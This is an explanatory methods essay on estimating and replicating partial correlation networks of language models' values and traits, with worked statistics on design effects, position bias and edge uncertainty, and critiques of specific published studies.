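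(The denominator is this simple because honesty and caution have equal variances here.) If the models had differed half as much and the contexts twice as much, the pooled correlation would have been −0.6. So the sign of the correlation can depend on how varied the researcher's chosen models and contexts are. Partial correlations are computed from the same covariances, so a pooled network has this problem too.

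Researchers can solve this by analysing the levels separately. For the within-model network, they subtract each model's average honesty score from its individual honesty scores, and do the same for every other value. This centres each value separately, unlike the centring that produces ipsative scores. They can then estimate a second network from the model averages if there are enough models.

### Why more runs do not add rows

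In a comparison of language models, the independent unit is the model, however many answers it gives. Running each model many times therefore doesn't make up for having few models. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares repeated runs to a reading experiment. One participant who reads 40 sentences provides 40 observations but is still one participant. Treating a model's answers as separate participants is called pseudoreplication.

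The survey statistician Leslie Kish's design effect shows how much information the repetition adds. For $m$ models with $k$ runs each, where $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between models:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(k-1)\rho,\qquad\text{effective rows}=\frac{mk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With 50 models, 20 runs of each, and 90% of the variance lying between models, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.9 = 18.1. The 1,000 rows therefore carry as much information as about 55 independent rows (1,000 / 18.1). Running each model once would have given 50, and adding more runs could not raise the number above about 56 (50 / 0.9).

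Strictly, this formula applies to averages. For the correlation between two unrelated values, each with 90% of its variance between models, the 0.9 has to be squared, which gives about 61 rows. Both results are far below 1,000.

This mistake can fill a network with false edges. With ten values and the usual EBICglasso setting, and ignoring shrinkage, an edge has to be stronger than about 0.11 to survive if the software counts 1,000 independent rows. With 55 rows, the threshold is about 0.38, so the mistake would make any edge between those two figures look like a finding.

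The same arithmetic applies when the rows are contexts. Didenko and colleagues ran each scenario 30 or 50 times at a temperature of zero, where the answers hardly vary. They obtained 6,338 to 11,200 usable answers from each model. With design effects of 22.7 to 50, they estimated an effective sample of 214 to 296, roughly the number of scenarios.

Repetition does make each row more accurate. If 10% of the variance in single-run scores is independent noise, a true correlation of 0.50 will appear as 0.45, and averaging 20 runs will bring it back to almost 0.50. But further runs soon add little. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis by Žatuchin in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a measure of how well scores generalise from only 0.347 to 0.365. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also explains that averaging reduces the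 noise from runs, but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the temperature or the model.

The simplest approach is therefore to average the runs and give each model one row. When bootstrapping, the researcher should resample whole models. A multilevel model, which estimates the variation at each level, can use all the answers. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) takes a similar approach to compare models before and after alignment training, with a separate baseline for each model, temperature and prompt. But Lin suggests that such methods need at least about 20 models to estimate the variances stably. With fewer than five, Lin recommends treating the results as describing only those models.

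### MOSAIC: fifteen runs of three models

In *MOSAIC*, Coppolillo and Ferrara (2026) report striking correlations between a language model's values. MOSAIC is a set of tests that includes nine questionnaires on morality, values and personality. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B each completed the tests five times at a temperature of 0.6. Coppolillo and Ferrara then compared the correlations between the scores with published correlations from people.

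Some correlations were similar to those in people, such as the positive one between empathic concern and caring, but most of the human correlations were missing or reversed. Tradition correlated negatively with loyalty, and security with authority, although both correlations are strongly positive in people. Egalitarianism on a questionnaire by Schwartz correlated negatively with equality on a moral foundations questionnaire, even though the two scales are supposed to measure much the same principle. Support for social dominance had a strong positive correlation with caring.

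Coppolillo and Ferrara take the reversals as a sign that the models may lack coherent internal representations of these values. They reject noise as an explanation because each model gave almost the same answers every time. The standard deviation of a model's total score was at most 1.4 on the moral foundations questionnaire and 2.3 on Schwartz's.

However, this consistency makes the correlations much less informative. If 98% of the variance lies between models, 15 runs are worth about three independent rows (15 / (1 + 4 × 0.98)). Three points lie in a plane, so three fixed profiles can differ in at most two independent ways, whether the researcher measures five values or fifty. Each value has only three scores, one per profile, such as low, high, high, so many values are bound to have similar or opposite patterns.

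Strong correlations are therefore easy to get by chance. If two unrelated values are normally distributed, their correlation across three models has a 50% chance of exceeding 0.71 in absolute value and a 29% chance of exceeding 0.90. It would have to reach 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. Someone who treated 15 rows as independent would accept 0.51. Three models are too few for a partial correlation network, because controlling for just one other value makes every remaining correlation exactly 1 or −1.

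The result for equality shows that a small difference in scores might be enough to reverse the sign of a correlation. Gemini scored significantly lower on equality than the other two models, while all three had similar results on Schwartz's questionnaire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Gemini, Llama and Qwen scored 3.0, 4.5 and 4.6 for equality, and 5.3, 5.1 and 5.2 for egalitarianism. The correlation would be −0.84, although the egalitarianism scores are nearly the same. A slightly lower egalitarianism score for Gemini could have made the correlation positive.

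The reversals may still accurately describe how these three products differ, but they can't establish a structure inside any of them. If a model gives the same answers every time, its egalitarianism and equality scores never change, so we can't see whether they would rise and fall together. To find out, Coppolillo and Ferrara would have to vary the context given to each model. Adding more models, which they suggest as future work, would give better evidence about differences between models but would leave this question open. They also say that their experiment aims only to validate the benchmark, not to reach general conclusions about language models, which is more defensible than their remarks about internal representations.

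### Which rows suit which claim?

A network can summarise data from any of the five kinds of row, as long as the claim is only about those rows. A network estimated across different models is the most useful to a customer choosing between products, since it could help to predict a new model's caution from its honesty. Personas make more sense as rows for someone building simulated characters. Repeated runs are useful mainly for measuring noise.

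To support the claim that a network describes how a model's judgments are organised, a researcher needs data in which each row is a context. This would mean scoring every value in each of several hundred varied situations and averaging a few runs per situation. Wording each situation in different ways would help separate the effects of its content from those of its phrasing. The researcher could then estimate a separate network for each of several models. If the networks agree, that is evidence that the models share a structure, which a single network estimated from model averages can't provide.

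Fine-tuned variants of a model are the most suitable respondents for testing whether a network predicts the effects of training. Different contexts are a weaker guide, because a medical question might make a model more cautious and less honest, while training on careful, truthful answers might increase both caution and honesty. Ideally, the developer would train many variants towards different, randomly chosen values and record how far every value moved from the original model. To learn only how honesty training affects caution, the developer could do without a network and compare the caution of several copies trained for honesty with that of several trained on neutral material.

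## What have network studies of language models found so far?

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have estimated a penalised partial correlation network from a language model's own value judgments, moral foundations or personality traits. Researchers have applied network methods to language models, but the nodes were imagined scenes, study habits, symptoms of distress or written rules for chatbots, and in most cases the model was role-playing someone else. These studies help show how the method behaves with a model's answers, but they provide very little direct evidence about how a model's values are related.

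Research on the values themselves has mostly used methods other than network analysis. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) comes fairly close to a network study. It tests a theory that moral judgments rest on a few basic concerns, with care and fairness in one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. In rank correlations between the models' average scores, the strongest were among loyalty, authority and sanctity, as the theory predicts, but care correlated more strongly with sanctity and authority than with fairness. The paper suggests this is because every developer tries to prevent toxic answers, whatever else it values. Partial correlations could show whether care and authority are related only through sanctity, but the estimates would be rough because the data have only one row per model.

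Plisiecki and colleagues looked for a shared dimension rather than edges. Other studies draw networks of words. For example, *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares the centrality and communities of people's and models' word-association networks.

### Imagination networks

The closest study in method is *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, by Saurabh Ranjan and Brian Odegaard. They used two questionnaires that ask people to imagine something and rate how vivid it is. One covers eight visual scenes, such as a rising sun or a railway station, with four items each. The other covers seven kinds of sensation, such as smell and touch, with three items each. Ranjan and Odegaard treated every item as a node and estimated the networks with EBICglasso at the usual setting of 0.5. For comparison, they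 had 2,743 sets of human answers from Florida, Poland and London.

The six models were open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. Each played 200 characters, described in a few everyday statements, under five conditions. Four conditions added an instruction describing the character's imagination as absent, weak, typical or extremely vivid, and the fifth had no such instruction. This produced 1,000 simulations per model for each questionnaire, of which Ranjan and Odegaard kept 600, chosen to match the spread of people's total scores as closely as possible. They did all this twice, once with a fresh conversation for every item and once with the whole questionnaire in one conversation.

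The human networks resembled one another much more than they resembled the models' networks. The median correlation of expected influence was 0.66 for visual scenes and 0.76 for sensations between human groups, compared with 0.13 and 0.09 between models and people. The human networks had between four and six communities, which matched the kinds of sensation closely and the kinds of scene less closely. When the models rated each item in a fresh conversation, five of their six networks for visual scenes had just one community.

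The human correlations are slightly inflated because some of the groups overlap. One of them, at 0.999, compares the full Polish sample with a pooled sample that contains it. For the sensations, the only comparison between separate samples is Florida with London, at 0.43. For the scenes, Florida and the full Polish sample correlate at 0.60. Both correlations are still far above the typical result for a model, although one version of Gemma 3 reached 0.55 with the Polish sample when it answered in a single conversation.

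Ranjan and Odegaard also had trouble estimating their networks. Polychoric correlations gave unstable centrality, mainly in the models' networks, so the published networks use Spearman correlations. The instability may have arisen because answers barely varied. Characters with no mental imagery averaged a total of 43.2 on the 32 visual items, or 1.35 per item, so at least 65% of their ratings were 1.

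Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that the models' networks had so little structure because models have no bodily experience. In their view, two scenes are vivid for the same people because the scenes draw on overlapping memories, and a model trained on text has no such memories. They point out that language models can match people's judgments of how similar two colours are, which a model can learn from text, so the failure seems specific to imagination.

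But the way the study created its rows could produce the same result. The instructions about imagination had an enormous effect. The average total for the visual scenes rose from 43.2 for characters with no imagery to 141.3 for those with extremely vivid imagery, on a scale from 32 to 160. An instruction like this raises or lowers every rating together. Suppose it made every pair of the 32 ratings correlate at 0.8. With $p$ items that all correlate at $r$, each partial correlation is:

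$$\frac{r}{1+(p-2)\,r}=\frac{0.8}{1+30\times0.8}\approx0.03$$

A network whose edges are all equally weak has no separate groups for an algorithm to find. Its nodes are also equally central, so any differences in estimated centrality would be sampling error and wouldn't match the human pattern.

Using fresh conversations makes this worse, because any further structure then has to come from the short character descriptions. Someone's job or hobbies may have little to do with whether they imagine smells better than sounds. People do differ in this way, and a text-trained model could surely play a character who has lost the sense of smell. If some of the characters had been like that, the smell items would probably have formed a community.

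Ranjan and Odegaard matched the models' total scores to people's, and they argue that this rules out overall imagination ability as an explanation. Matching made the totals more alike, though every model's distribution still differed significantly from every human one. But two groups with the same spread of totals can still differ in how much their ratings vary for reasons other than overall ability. People's ratings have a strong general factor and weaker factors for particular scenes, and the models' rows may have lacked the weaker factors.

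The results from the single conversations fit this explanation better than the one about bodies. In those conversations, one version of Gemma 3 had five communities for each questionnaire. Ranjan and Odegaard compared groupings with an index that is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are as similar as chance would make them. For the visual scenes, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.30 against people, within the range between human groups (0.27 to 0.40). For the sensations, the best model scored 0.54, well below the human minimum of 0.87. Access to its previous answers doesn't give a model a body, but it could help the model keep neighbouring answers consistent, which might create communities without any memory of real scenes.

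Neither explanation is established. Estimating a separate network for each instruction would help decide between them, because it would remove the main source of shared variation. If the models still produced a single community, even when playing characters whose senses differed, their lack of a body would be a more convincing explanation. Testing newer models would also help, since these six are now well behind the best. A study of values could have the same problem. Telling a model to play saints, ordinary people and villains would probably put all the virtues in one large community, because they would all vary with the instruction.

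### Simulated students and academics

*Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (Vogelsmeier, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) applied EBICglasso to a questionnaire about motivation and study habits. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Large each generated about 1,000 fictional students and their answers to 44 questions. Data cleaning left between 606 and 984 students per model. Each model's network had five nodes: interest in the work, confidence, test anxiety, use of learning strategies, and self-regulation, which includes persisting with dull material.

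In all five networks, learning strategies were connected to interest, confidence and self-regulation, and test anxiety had a negative edge with self-regulation. But test anxiety had a strong positive edge with learning strategies in the networks for Claude, Llama and Mistral, and none in Gemini's. Interest and confidence had a negative edge in Claude's network and none in Gemini's. So a network from one model may not hold for another, even when both play the same kind of person. Vogelsmeier and colleagues had no human sample of their own, so they could compare the networks only with earlier research on the questionnaire.

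At least one of the odd edges may come from the wording of the items. In a factor analysis of Claude's answers, four of the 13 items on learning strategies grouped with test anxiety. These items describe repeating facts, memorising them or copying out notes, which anxious students might well do before a test. The edge between the two scales may therefore depend on these four items, and a network of single items would have made this easier to see.

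The nodes were also highly predictable from one another. On average, the other nodes accounted for 68% of a node's variance in GPT-4o's network and 92% in Gemini's, where the figure for self-regulation was 97.6%. Vogelsmeier and colleagues say that this is far higher than in real data and may indicate overfitting. Overfitting is unlikely with so few nodes, since four predictors of pure noise would account for less than 1% of the variance in a sample this size. The students were probably too consistent, with those who scored high on one node also scoring high on the others. Nodes this predictable barely measure separate things, and small differences between them can decide which edges appear.

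In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compare GPT's answers to a short personality questionnaire with those of 111 Italian students. They stress that simulated answers must reproduce the variability of people's traits and the relations between those traits, as well as produce plausible scores.

An older study was more successful in reproducing a human structure. *PHDGPT* (De Duro, Improta and colleagues, 2024) asked GPT-3.5 to play psychology PhD students and professors, male and female, and complete a 42-item questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest. The characters faced five situations, such as preparing for an exam or publishing a paper, each in a positive, a negative and a neutral version. Running every prompt 300 times produced 18,000 completed questionnaires.

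De Duro and colleagues used exploratory graph analysis to find communities of items for each of the four kinds of academic. They compared the results with a network from 39,775 people, which had four communities because anxiety split into physical and emotional symptoms. The simulated students of both sexes and the female professors also had four communities, but the male professors had three. Between 76% and 90% of the items were in a community made up mainly of items from their own scale. If all 42 items had been in one community, the figure would have been 33%.

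The male professors' missing community does not support strong conclusions. When De Duro and colleagues resampled the data, four of the items in that network stayed in the same community only slightly more often than chance. Resampling probably overstated even this stability, because the 4,500 completed questionnaires for each kind of academic came from only 15 prompts.

The tone of the prompt had a large effect in this study too. Simulated male PhD students who were about to publish a paper scored 23 for stress in the positive version and 31 in the negative one. Yet these networks had more than one community, unlike most of the imagination networks. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 answered all the items in one reply, so its answer to one item about anxiety could influence its answer to the next. If so, the communities formed partly because GPT-3.5 recognised similar questions.

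GPT-3.5 also explained each rating in words, and more recent work has focused on such explanations. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) covers nine models and three questionnaires, and finds that the models' questionnaire scores can be recovered from emotional and network features of their texts.

### Choosing principles for a chatbot

In *C3AI*, the study with nodes most like values, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used exploratory graph analysis to shorten a constitution. A constitution is the written list of principles that developers use to train a model in Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic. A typical principle is to choose the less harmful of two responses.

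Each row in the data is a conversation with two possible responses to the user, and each column is a principle. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, chose between the two responses once for every principle. The entry is 1 if Llama chose the response a person had preferred, and 0 otherwise.

This network describes how one small model, Llama, applies principles that it has been told to follow. It doesn't describe human values, because the human choices mostly affect how the data are coded. If Llama picks the same response under two principles, both get a 1 or both get a 0, whatever the person preferred. The network also doesn't show what Llama would choose without a principle. Kyrychenko and colleagues describe the edges simply as correlations, although exploratory graph analysis normally uses partial correlations.

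It is unclear how much the principles influenced Llama's choices. Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote 50 test examples, each with a response that fitted a particular principle. Llama chose that response 90% of the time when given the right principle, and 77% of the time when given a principle meant for a different question. They explain that many of the principles also applied to the other questions. But Llama may also have preferred the better response regardless of the principle, which would create correlations between principles that have little in common.

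Kyrychenko and colleagues found six communities among 185 principles from several sources, using 1,800 conversations. To test safety training, they used only the 58 principles of Anthropic's constitution and 300 conversations from a collection about harmful requests, which is a small sample for a network with 1,653 possible edges. They dropped redundant principles, then kept only those that were well connected to their community and stayed in it across resamples of the data. Four of the 15 remaining principles are about not offending people from non-Western or less industrialised cultures, so the method did not remove every near-duplicate.

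Kyrychenko and colleagues then trained two copies of a model based on Llama 3 8B, one with all 58 principles and one with the 15, and compared both with the original:

| Benchmark | Original model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| Handling misuse (higher is better) | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
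| General knowledge (higher is better) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| Mathematics (higher is better) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The model trained on 15 principles resisted jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving unsafe answers) better than the one trained on 58. It also showed less exaggerated safety, meaning that it refused fewer harmless requests. The other differences between the two were small, so the much shorter constitution worked at least as well in this case. This result may not depend on using the network to choose the principles. A model trained on 15 principles picked at random might have done just as well, but Kyrychenko and colleagues did not train one.

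The trained models also did badly on many of the principles. A separate copy of Llama compared their responses with the original model's, one principle at a time. Across all 58 principles, it chose the 15-principle model's responses only 46% of the time. It chose them only 21% of the time for a principle about showing ethical awareness without sounding condescending, even though the model had been trained on that principle.

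### Edges without interventions

Kyrychenko and colleagues came close to testing what the edges in their network mean. They had a network of 58 principles, trained a model on 15 of them, and measured how well its responses fitted all 58. If an edge shows that two principles depend on each other, the training should have had the most effect on the other principles with the strongest edges to those 15. The paper doesn't compare the edges with the results for the remaining 43 principles, which would have been a simple first check.

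None of the other partial correlation studies checks its network against an intervention either. Ranjan and Odegaard changed their models' answers with instructions about imagination, and De Duro and colleagues did so with positive and negative prompts. Both studies used the resulting variation to estimate a network, but neither used the network to predict the effect of a change. Vogelsmeier and colleagues compared edges only with theory and with earlier findings about students.

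Two studies take a causal approach, though neither uses a partial correlation network. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) draws causal graphs of models' values. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025), by Lee, Hwang and colleagues, including Borsboom, studies symptoms instead.

Lee and colleagues found patterns in the internal activations of twelve open models that corresponded to twelve symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity. They then strengthened one pattern at a time while the model answered the same 30 questions about the symptoms for 25 rounds. Before each answer, they showed the model only its previous answers to the other 29 questions. They then ran another 25 rounds without strengthening the pattern.

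Strengthening one symptom of depression or mania also activated the other symptoms of that disorder, with less effect on symptoms of the other disorder. Many symptoms remained active after the intervention ended. Lee and colleagues used a causal discovery algorithm to build a network from these data, which had dense connections within each disorder and few between them.

This is much better evidence of influence between nodes than a correlation across personas. But a model with 29 gloomy answers in its context may produce a gloomy thirtieth only because that keeps the text coherent. Lee and colleagues argue that coherence is not the full explanation. In a separate experiment, models with several active symptoms were harder to return to normal with an instruction than models with only one, even though the text from models with several symptoms should have been less coherent. Most of the models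 with fewer than four billion parameters showed the opposite pattern, so the argument applies mainly to the larger ones.

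## Would the same network come back in a second study?

Each network in the previous section comes from a single study, so some of its edges might disappear in a repeat of that study. Psychologists have argued since 2017 about whether this happens to symptom networks, and much of the argument is about what counts as the same network.

### The dispute over symptom networks

Forbes, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability*, compared the symptoms of depression and generalised anxiety in two surveys, of 9,282 and 8,841 people. They drew four kinds of network. The simplest, which used plain correlations as edges, was stable. The other three were meant to isolate the relation between two symptoms from the influence of the rest. These were a penalised network of the kind described earlier, a relative importance network, which weights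 an edge by how much one symptom contributes to predicting another, and a directed acyclic graph, whose edges are arrows that never form a loop.

These three kinds of network replicated poorly. Estimating each kind in both surveys gave six networks, and only 13–21% of edges appeared consistently across them. In addition, 44% of the symptoms ranked as the most influential in at least one network on at least one centrality measure.

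Forbes and colleagues think measurement error is a likely reason that symptom networks replicate poorly. Controlling for other symptoms removes much of the real variation in a symptom but none of the error. Suppose 30% of the variance in a symptom's rating is error and the other symptoms predict 60% of the variance. The partial correlation then uses the remaining 40%, three quarters of which is error. A network that used a single rating of a language model's honesty would have the same problem.

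Borsboom, Fried and colleagues (2017), in *False alarm?*, reanalysed the same data and found the opposite: every kind of network replicated very well, both between the surveys and between halves of each survey. They said that Forbes and colleagues had not followed the usual procedure for relative importance networks and had ignored how questions were skipped in the interviews. If interviewers skip the later questions when someone denies the main symptoms, and researchers record the skipped symptoms as absent, those symptoms will correlate strongly. Researchers studying a language model could make the same mistake by giving every refusal the lowest score on all values.

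Borsboom and colleagues also objected that different kinds of network need not match. This makes the 13–21% figure hard to interpret, because it mixes differences between the surveys with those between the methods. But Forbes and colleagues had also reported poor agreement within each method, and they repeated their conclusion in *Further evidence that psychopathology networks have limited replicability and utility*.

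A second round of the dispute used 403 people who reported 16 symptoms twice, a week apart. Forbes and colleagues complained that a statistical test had found "no significant differences when in fact they had a multitude of differences". Fried, van Borkulo and Epskamp (2020), in *On the Importance of Estimating Parameter Uncertainty in Network Psychometrics*, replied that two estimates will almost always differ, and that only a test can show whether they differ by more than chance. They also blamed the polychoric correlations, since most people had reported few symptoms and the answers were heavily skewed. Spearman correlations gave better results:

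| In the second week | Polychoric | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Edges that appeared again with the same sign | 55 of 78 (71%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Edges that changed sign | 4 of 78 (5%) | 0 of 80 |
| Missing edges that were missing again | 23 of 42 (55%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

The 81% is less impressive than it sounds, because the second Spearman network had about 64% of all possible edges. Even if those edges had been placed at random, about 64% of the first week's edges would have appeared again. Fried and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether replicating 75% of edges is good or bad, and they provide software to simulate how many should replicate in a given study.

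The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that the ranking of symptoms by centrality was unstable in these data, with a correlation stability (CS) coefficient of only 0.13. Forbes, Wright and Markon, in *On Unreplicable Inferences in Psychopathology Symptom Networks*, say that everyone's examples show unreliable edge estimates. Their critics consider a difference between two networks meaningful only if it is statistically significant. Forbes and colleagues reply that if the conclusions about particular symptoms change from one sample to the next, the networks are of little use, even if chance explains the change.

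### How both sides can be right

The uncertainty of a single edge is easy to calculate. One transforms the partial correlation $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error of } z=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-k-3}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent rows and $k$ is the number of other variables held constant, which is 18 in a network of 20 values. With 200 rows, the standard error is 1 / √179, or 0.075. An edge of 0.10 has a $z$ of 0.100, and adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from −0.046 to 0.247, or from −0.05 to 0.24 when converted back to correlations.

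| Independent rows | 95% interval for an estimate of 0.10 | Chance of detecting a true edge of 0.10 | Chance that its estimate has the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.26 to 0.43 | 8% | 29% |
| 200 | −0.05 to 0.24 | 27% | 9% |
| 800 | 0.03 to 0.17 | 80% | 0.3% |

(Detecting means reaching significance at the 5% level. These figures are for partial correlations without a penalty.)

If two researchers each collect 200 rows from the same source, a true edge of 0.10 has a 27% chance of being significant in each study, and so about a 7% chance of being significant in both. Even if none of the network's 190 possible edges were real, each researcher would expect nine or ten to be significant at the 5% level.

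Yet the two networks could look very similar overall. If the true edge weights have a standard deviation of 0.15, the expected correlation between the two sets of estimates is about 0.80:

$$\frac{0.15^2}{0.15^2+0.075^2}=0.80$$

The strong edges account for most of this agreement, so one side could correctly report that the networks correlate at 0.80 while the other correctly reported that most of the weak edges did not reappear. Sampling error can't explain all the differences between the networks, because it should have been far smaller in the two surveys of about 9,000 people. The choice of method and the skipped questions probably mattered more there.

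If two studies produce similar networks overall, a developer can claim that the model's values form roughly the same pattern in both. But to know whether honesty is connected to caution, the developer needs to check whether that particular edge appears in both networks.

Strong edges usually come back, but they may not be very informative. *Network changes in psychopathological symptoms following cognitive behavioral therapy*, a study of patients at 29 clinics, found that edges above 0.1 were robust in all six networks. One of the strongest edges connected two nearly identical questions, about feeling lonely and feeling lonely even in company. Centrality was much less stable. The CS coefficient for expected influence was 0.36 before treatment, and afterwards it was 0.05 for patients who had recovered and 0.00 for the rest. Centrality was also unstable in language models' imagination networks,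 at least with polychoric correlations.

### How much evidence do published edges have?

In the most systematic check so far, *Statistical evidence in psychological networks*, Huth, Haslbeck and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 293 networks from 126 published papers and calculated a Bayes factor for every edge. A Bayes factor compares how well the data fit a network with the edge and one without it. If the edge is equally likely to be present or absent before seeing the data, a Bayes factor of 3 makes it 75% likely to be present, and a factor of 10 makes it 91% likely. Factors of 1/3 and 1/10 make it 75% and 91% likely to be absent.

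| Evidence for presence or absence | Bayes factor | Share of edges |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | Between 1/3 and 3 | One third |
| Weak | 3 to 10, or 1/10 to 1/3 | About half |
| Strong | Above 10, or below 1/10 | Less than 20% |

For more than four fifths of the edges, there was no strong evidence either way. Huth and colleagues say this doesn't make the published results wrong, but readers should be cautious about individual edges. This supports Forbes and colleagues on the point that matters most for interpreting individual edges. It also supports their critics, because an edge with weak evidence can easily vanish from a second sample even if the underlying network hasn't changed.

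In the preprint of *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks*, more data helped, and networks with more than 70 rows per possible edge had enough evidence to settle over half of their edges. By that standard, a network of ten values needs about 3,150 rows and one of 20 values about 13,300. A ten-value network with one row for each of 50 language models would have only 1.1 rows per possible edge. A network within one model, with a different context in each row, could reach 3,150 rows much more easily if the contexts really differed.

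A paper can also report the evidence for each edge. *Bilingualism in Context*, a study of Spanish–English speakers in the United States, has a network of 17 nodes and 136 possible edges. The paper reports strong evidence that 24 edges are present and 71 are absent, and leaves the other 41 undecided. Its diagram shows 39 edges but doesn't mark which 15 of them lack strong support.

This kind of report is possible even when the network as a whole is very uncertain. Twenty nodes allow more than 10<sup>57</sup> arrangements of present and absent edges, and no realistic data set could single out one of them. But *Bayesian Analysis of the Ordinal Markov Random Field* explains that a particular edge may be present in nearly all of the plausible arrangements, and then we can be confident that the edge is present.

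### What is a second study of a language model?

A psychologist usually repeats a survey by giving the same questionnaire to new people. Running the same prompts through a language model again may add few independent rows because of the design effect. A proper second sample needs new contexts, or new models if each row is a model.

A researcher can also keep the contexts and reword the questions. If the edge between honesty and caution disappears when "Is it acceptable to hide this?" becomes "Would it be wrong to conceal this?", the original wording probably produced it. Changing the response format, such as from ratings to scored written answers, is a harder test because the two formats have different biases. Even asking the questions in a single conversation instead of separate ones can affect the results, as it did in the imagination study.

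If an edge disappears when the study is repeated on a new version of the model, the original network may still have been accurate, because the developer may have changed the model. It makes sense to test new wordings and contexts on the old version first. Otherwise, a researcher could mistake an unstable measurement for a real effect of training.

In *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, Yazan (2026) measured the effect of option order on four recent models. Yazan asked each model which of two qualities, such as honesty or pride, a future update should improve. The 32 qualities made 496 pairs, and each pair appeared in both orders under eight framings. The framings varied whether the improvement had a downside, whether it was for the model or another assistant, and whether the model or its developers should choose. The four models gave 31,744 answers in total, each in a new conversation with reasoning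 turned off.

For a large share of the pairs, the winner depended on which option came first:

| Model | Pairs whose winner changed when the options swapped places | Position bias (0 = none, 1 = always the same position) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.8% | 0.07 |
| Gemma4-31B | 19.8% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.8% | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.2% | 0.45 |

(The percentages exclude pairs without a decisive answer.)

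Claude's high position bias suggests that most of its changes came from a consistent preference for one position. GPT-5.6-Terra's changes look more like the result of near-ties.

The average rankings were much steadier. With the four models combined, honesty won 84.3% of its comparisons in the basic framing and pride won only 9.7%. Yazan tested whether each quality's win rate differed from the basic framing when one feature of the framing changed. Only 26 of the 384 differences were significant after correction for the number of tests. Sixteen of the 26 occurred when the update was for another assistant instead of the model itself. For example, Claude's win rate for pride rose from 17.7% to 37.1%.

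Yazan concludes that the ordering is largely stable, which is reasonable for the top and bottom of the ranking. But the other 358 comparisons don't prove that nothing changed, just as a nonsignificant test doesn't prove that two symptom networks are identical. Each win rate is based on only 31 pairs, and the smallest significant shift Yazan describes is 11.3 percentage points, so smaller shifts could easily have gone unnoticed. The framings also changed the meaning of the question, not just its wording, and Yazan leaves rewording the qualities and instructions to future work.

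### Why stable averages don't imply stable edges

A new wording can change an edge without changing either value's average score, because averages don't show how two values vary together. Suppose a model's scores in three contexts are 3, 4 and 5, in that order, for both honesty and caution. With a new wording, the honesty scores stay the same but the caution scores become 5, 4 and 3. Both averages are still 4, but the correlation has changed from 1 to −1.

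Yazan's method shows how an average preference can persist even when many answers change. If reversing the order of a pair changed the winner, Yazan counted the pair as a tie and gave each quality half a win. Ties pull every win rate towards 50%, but honesty can still finish far above pride. The win rates would make poor nodes because, like full rankings, they are ipsative.

The effect on a network would depend on how the researcher arranged the options. Suppose that in each of many contexts, a model answers one two-option question about honesty and another about caution, and chooses each option half the time overall. A share $s$ of its answers depend only on position, independently for the two questions, and the true correlation between the remaining preferences is $\rho$. For a model like Claude Sonnet 5, with $s$ at 0.46, the expected correlations are:

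| Arrangement of the options | Formula | If $\rho$ = 0.50 | If $\rho$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order for each question | $(1-s)^2\rho$ | 0.15 | 0 |
| Same order for both questions, varying between contexts | $(1-s)^2\rho+s^2$ | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Both orders asked and averaged | $(1-s)\rho$ | 0.27 | 0 |

Random ordering hides most of the real correlation. Using the same order for both questions is worse, because it can create an edge between unrelated values. Averaging the two orders removes the false edge but still loses nearly half of the true correlation. The averages would be the same in all three arrangements, so comparing them would not reveal the problem. Asking several questions about each value would recover more of the lost correlation.

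A network is harder to reproduce when the values being measured vary little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, gave 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and mapped the answers to Schwartz's ten values. They describe each model's answers as varying around a stable centre. Of 21 representative models, 11 had less spread in their values than any national group of people. A narrow spread makes the average easy to estimate precisely, but it leaves less real variation for estimating a network, so the same amount of noise would distort the edges more.

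### Checks to make before trusting an edge

To check whether a network would replicate, a researcher with 600 contexts could estimate it from 300, then use it to predict honesty scores in the other 300 from the scores for the other values. If the predictions are no better than guessing the average honesty score, the network has probably fitted noise. All the paraphrases of a context should stay in the same half, so that the network isn't tested on prompts nearly identical to those used to estimate it. Strong edges can make the predictions accurate even if the weaker edges are unreliable, so the researcher should also estimate each edge separately in the two halves.

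The network comparison test, which Fried and colleagues recommend, checks whether two networks differ more than they would by chance. The software shuffles rows between the two data sets many times, re-estimates both networks each time, and records how much they differ. If the actual difference is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. When both data sets use the same contexts with different wordings, the shuffling should only swap the two versions of each context, because those versions are not independent.

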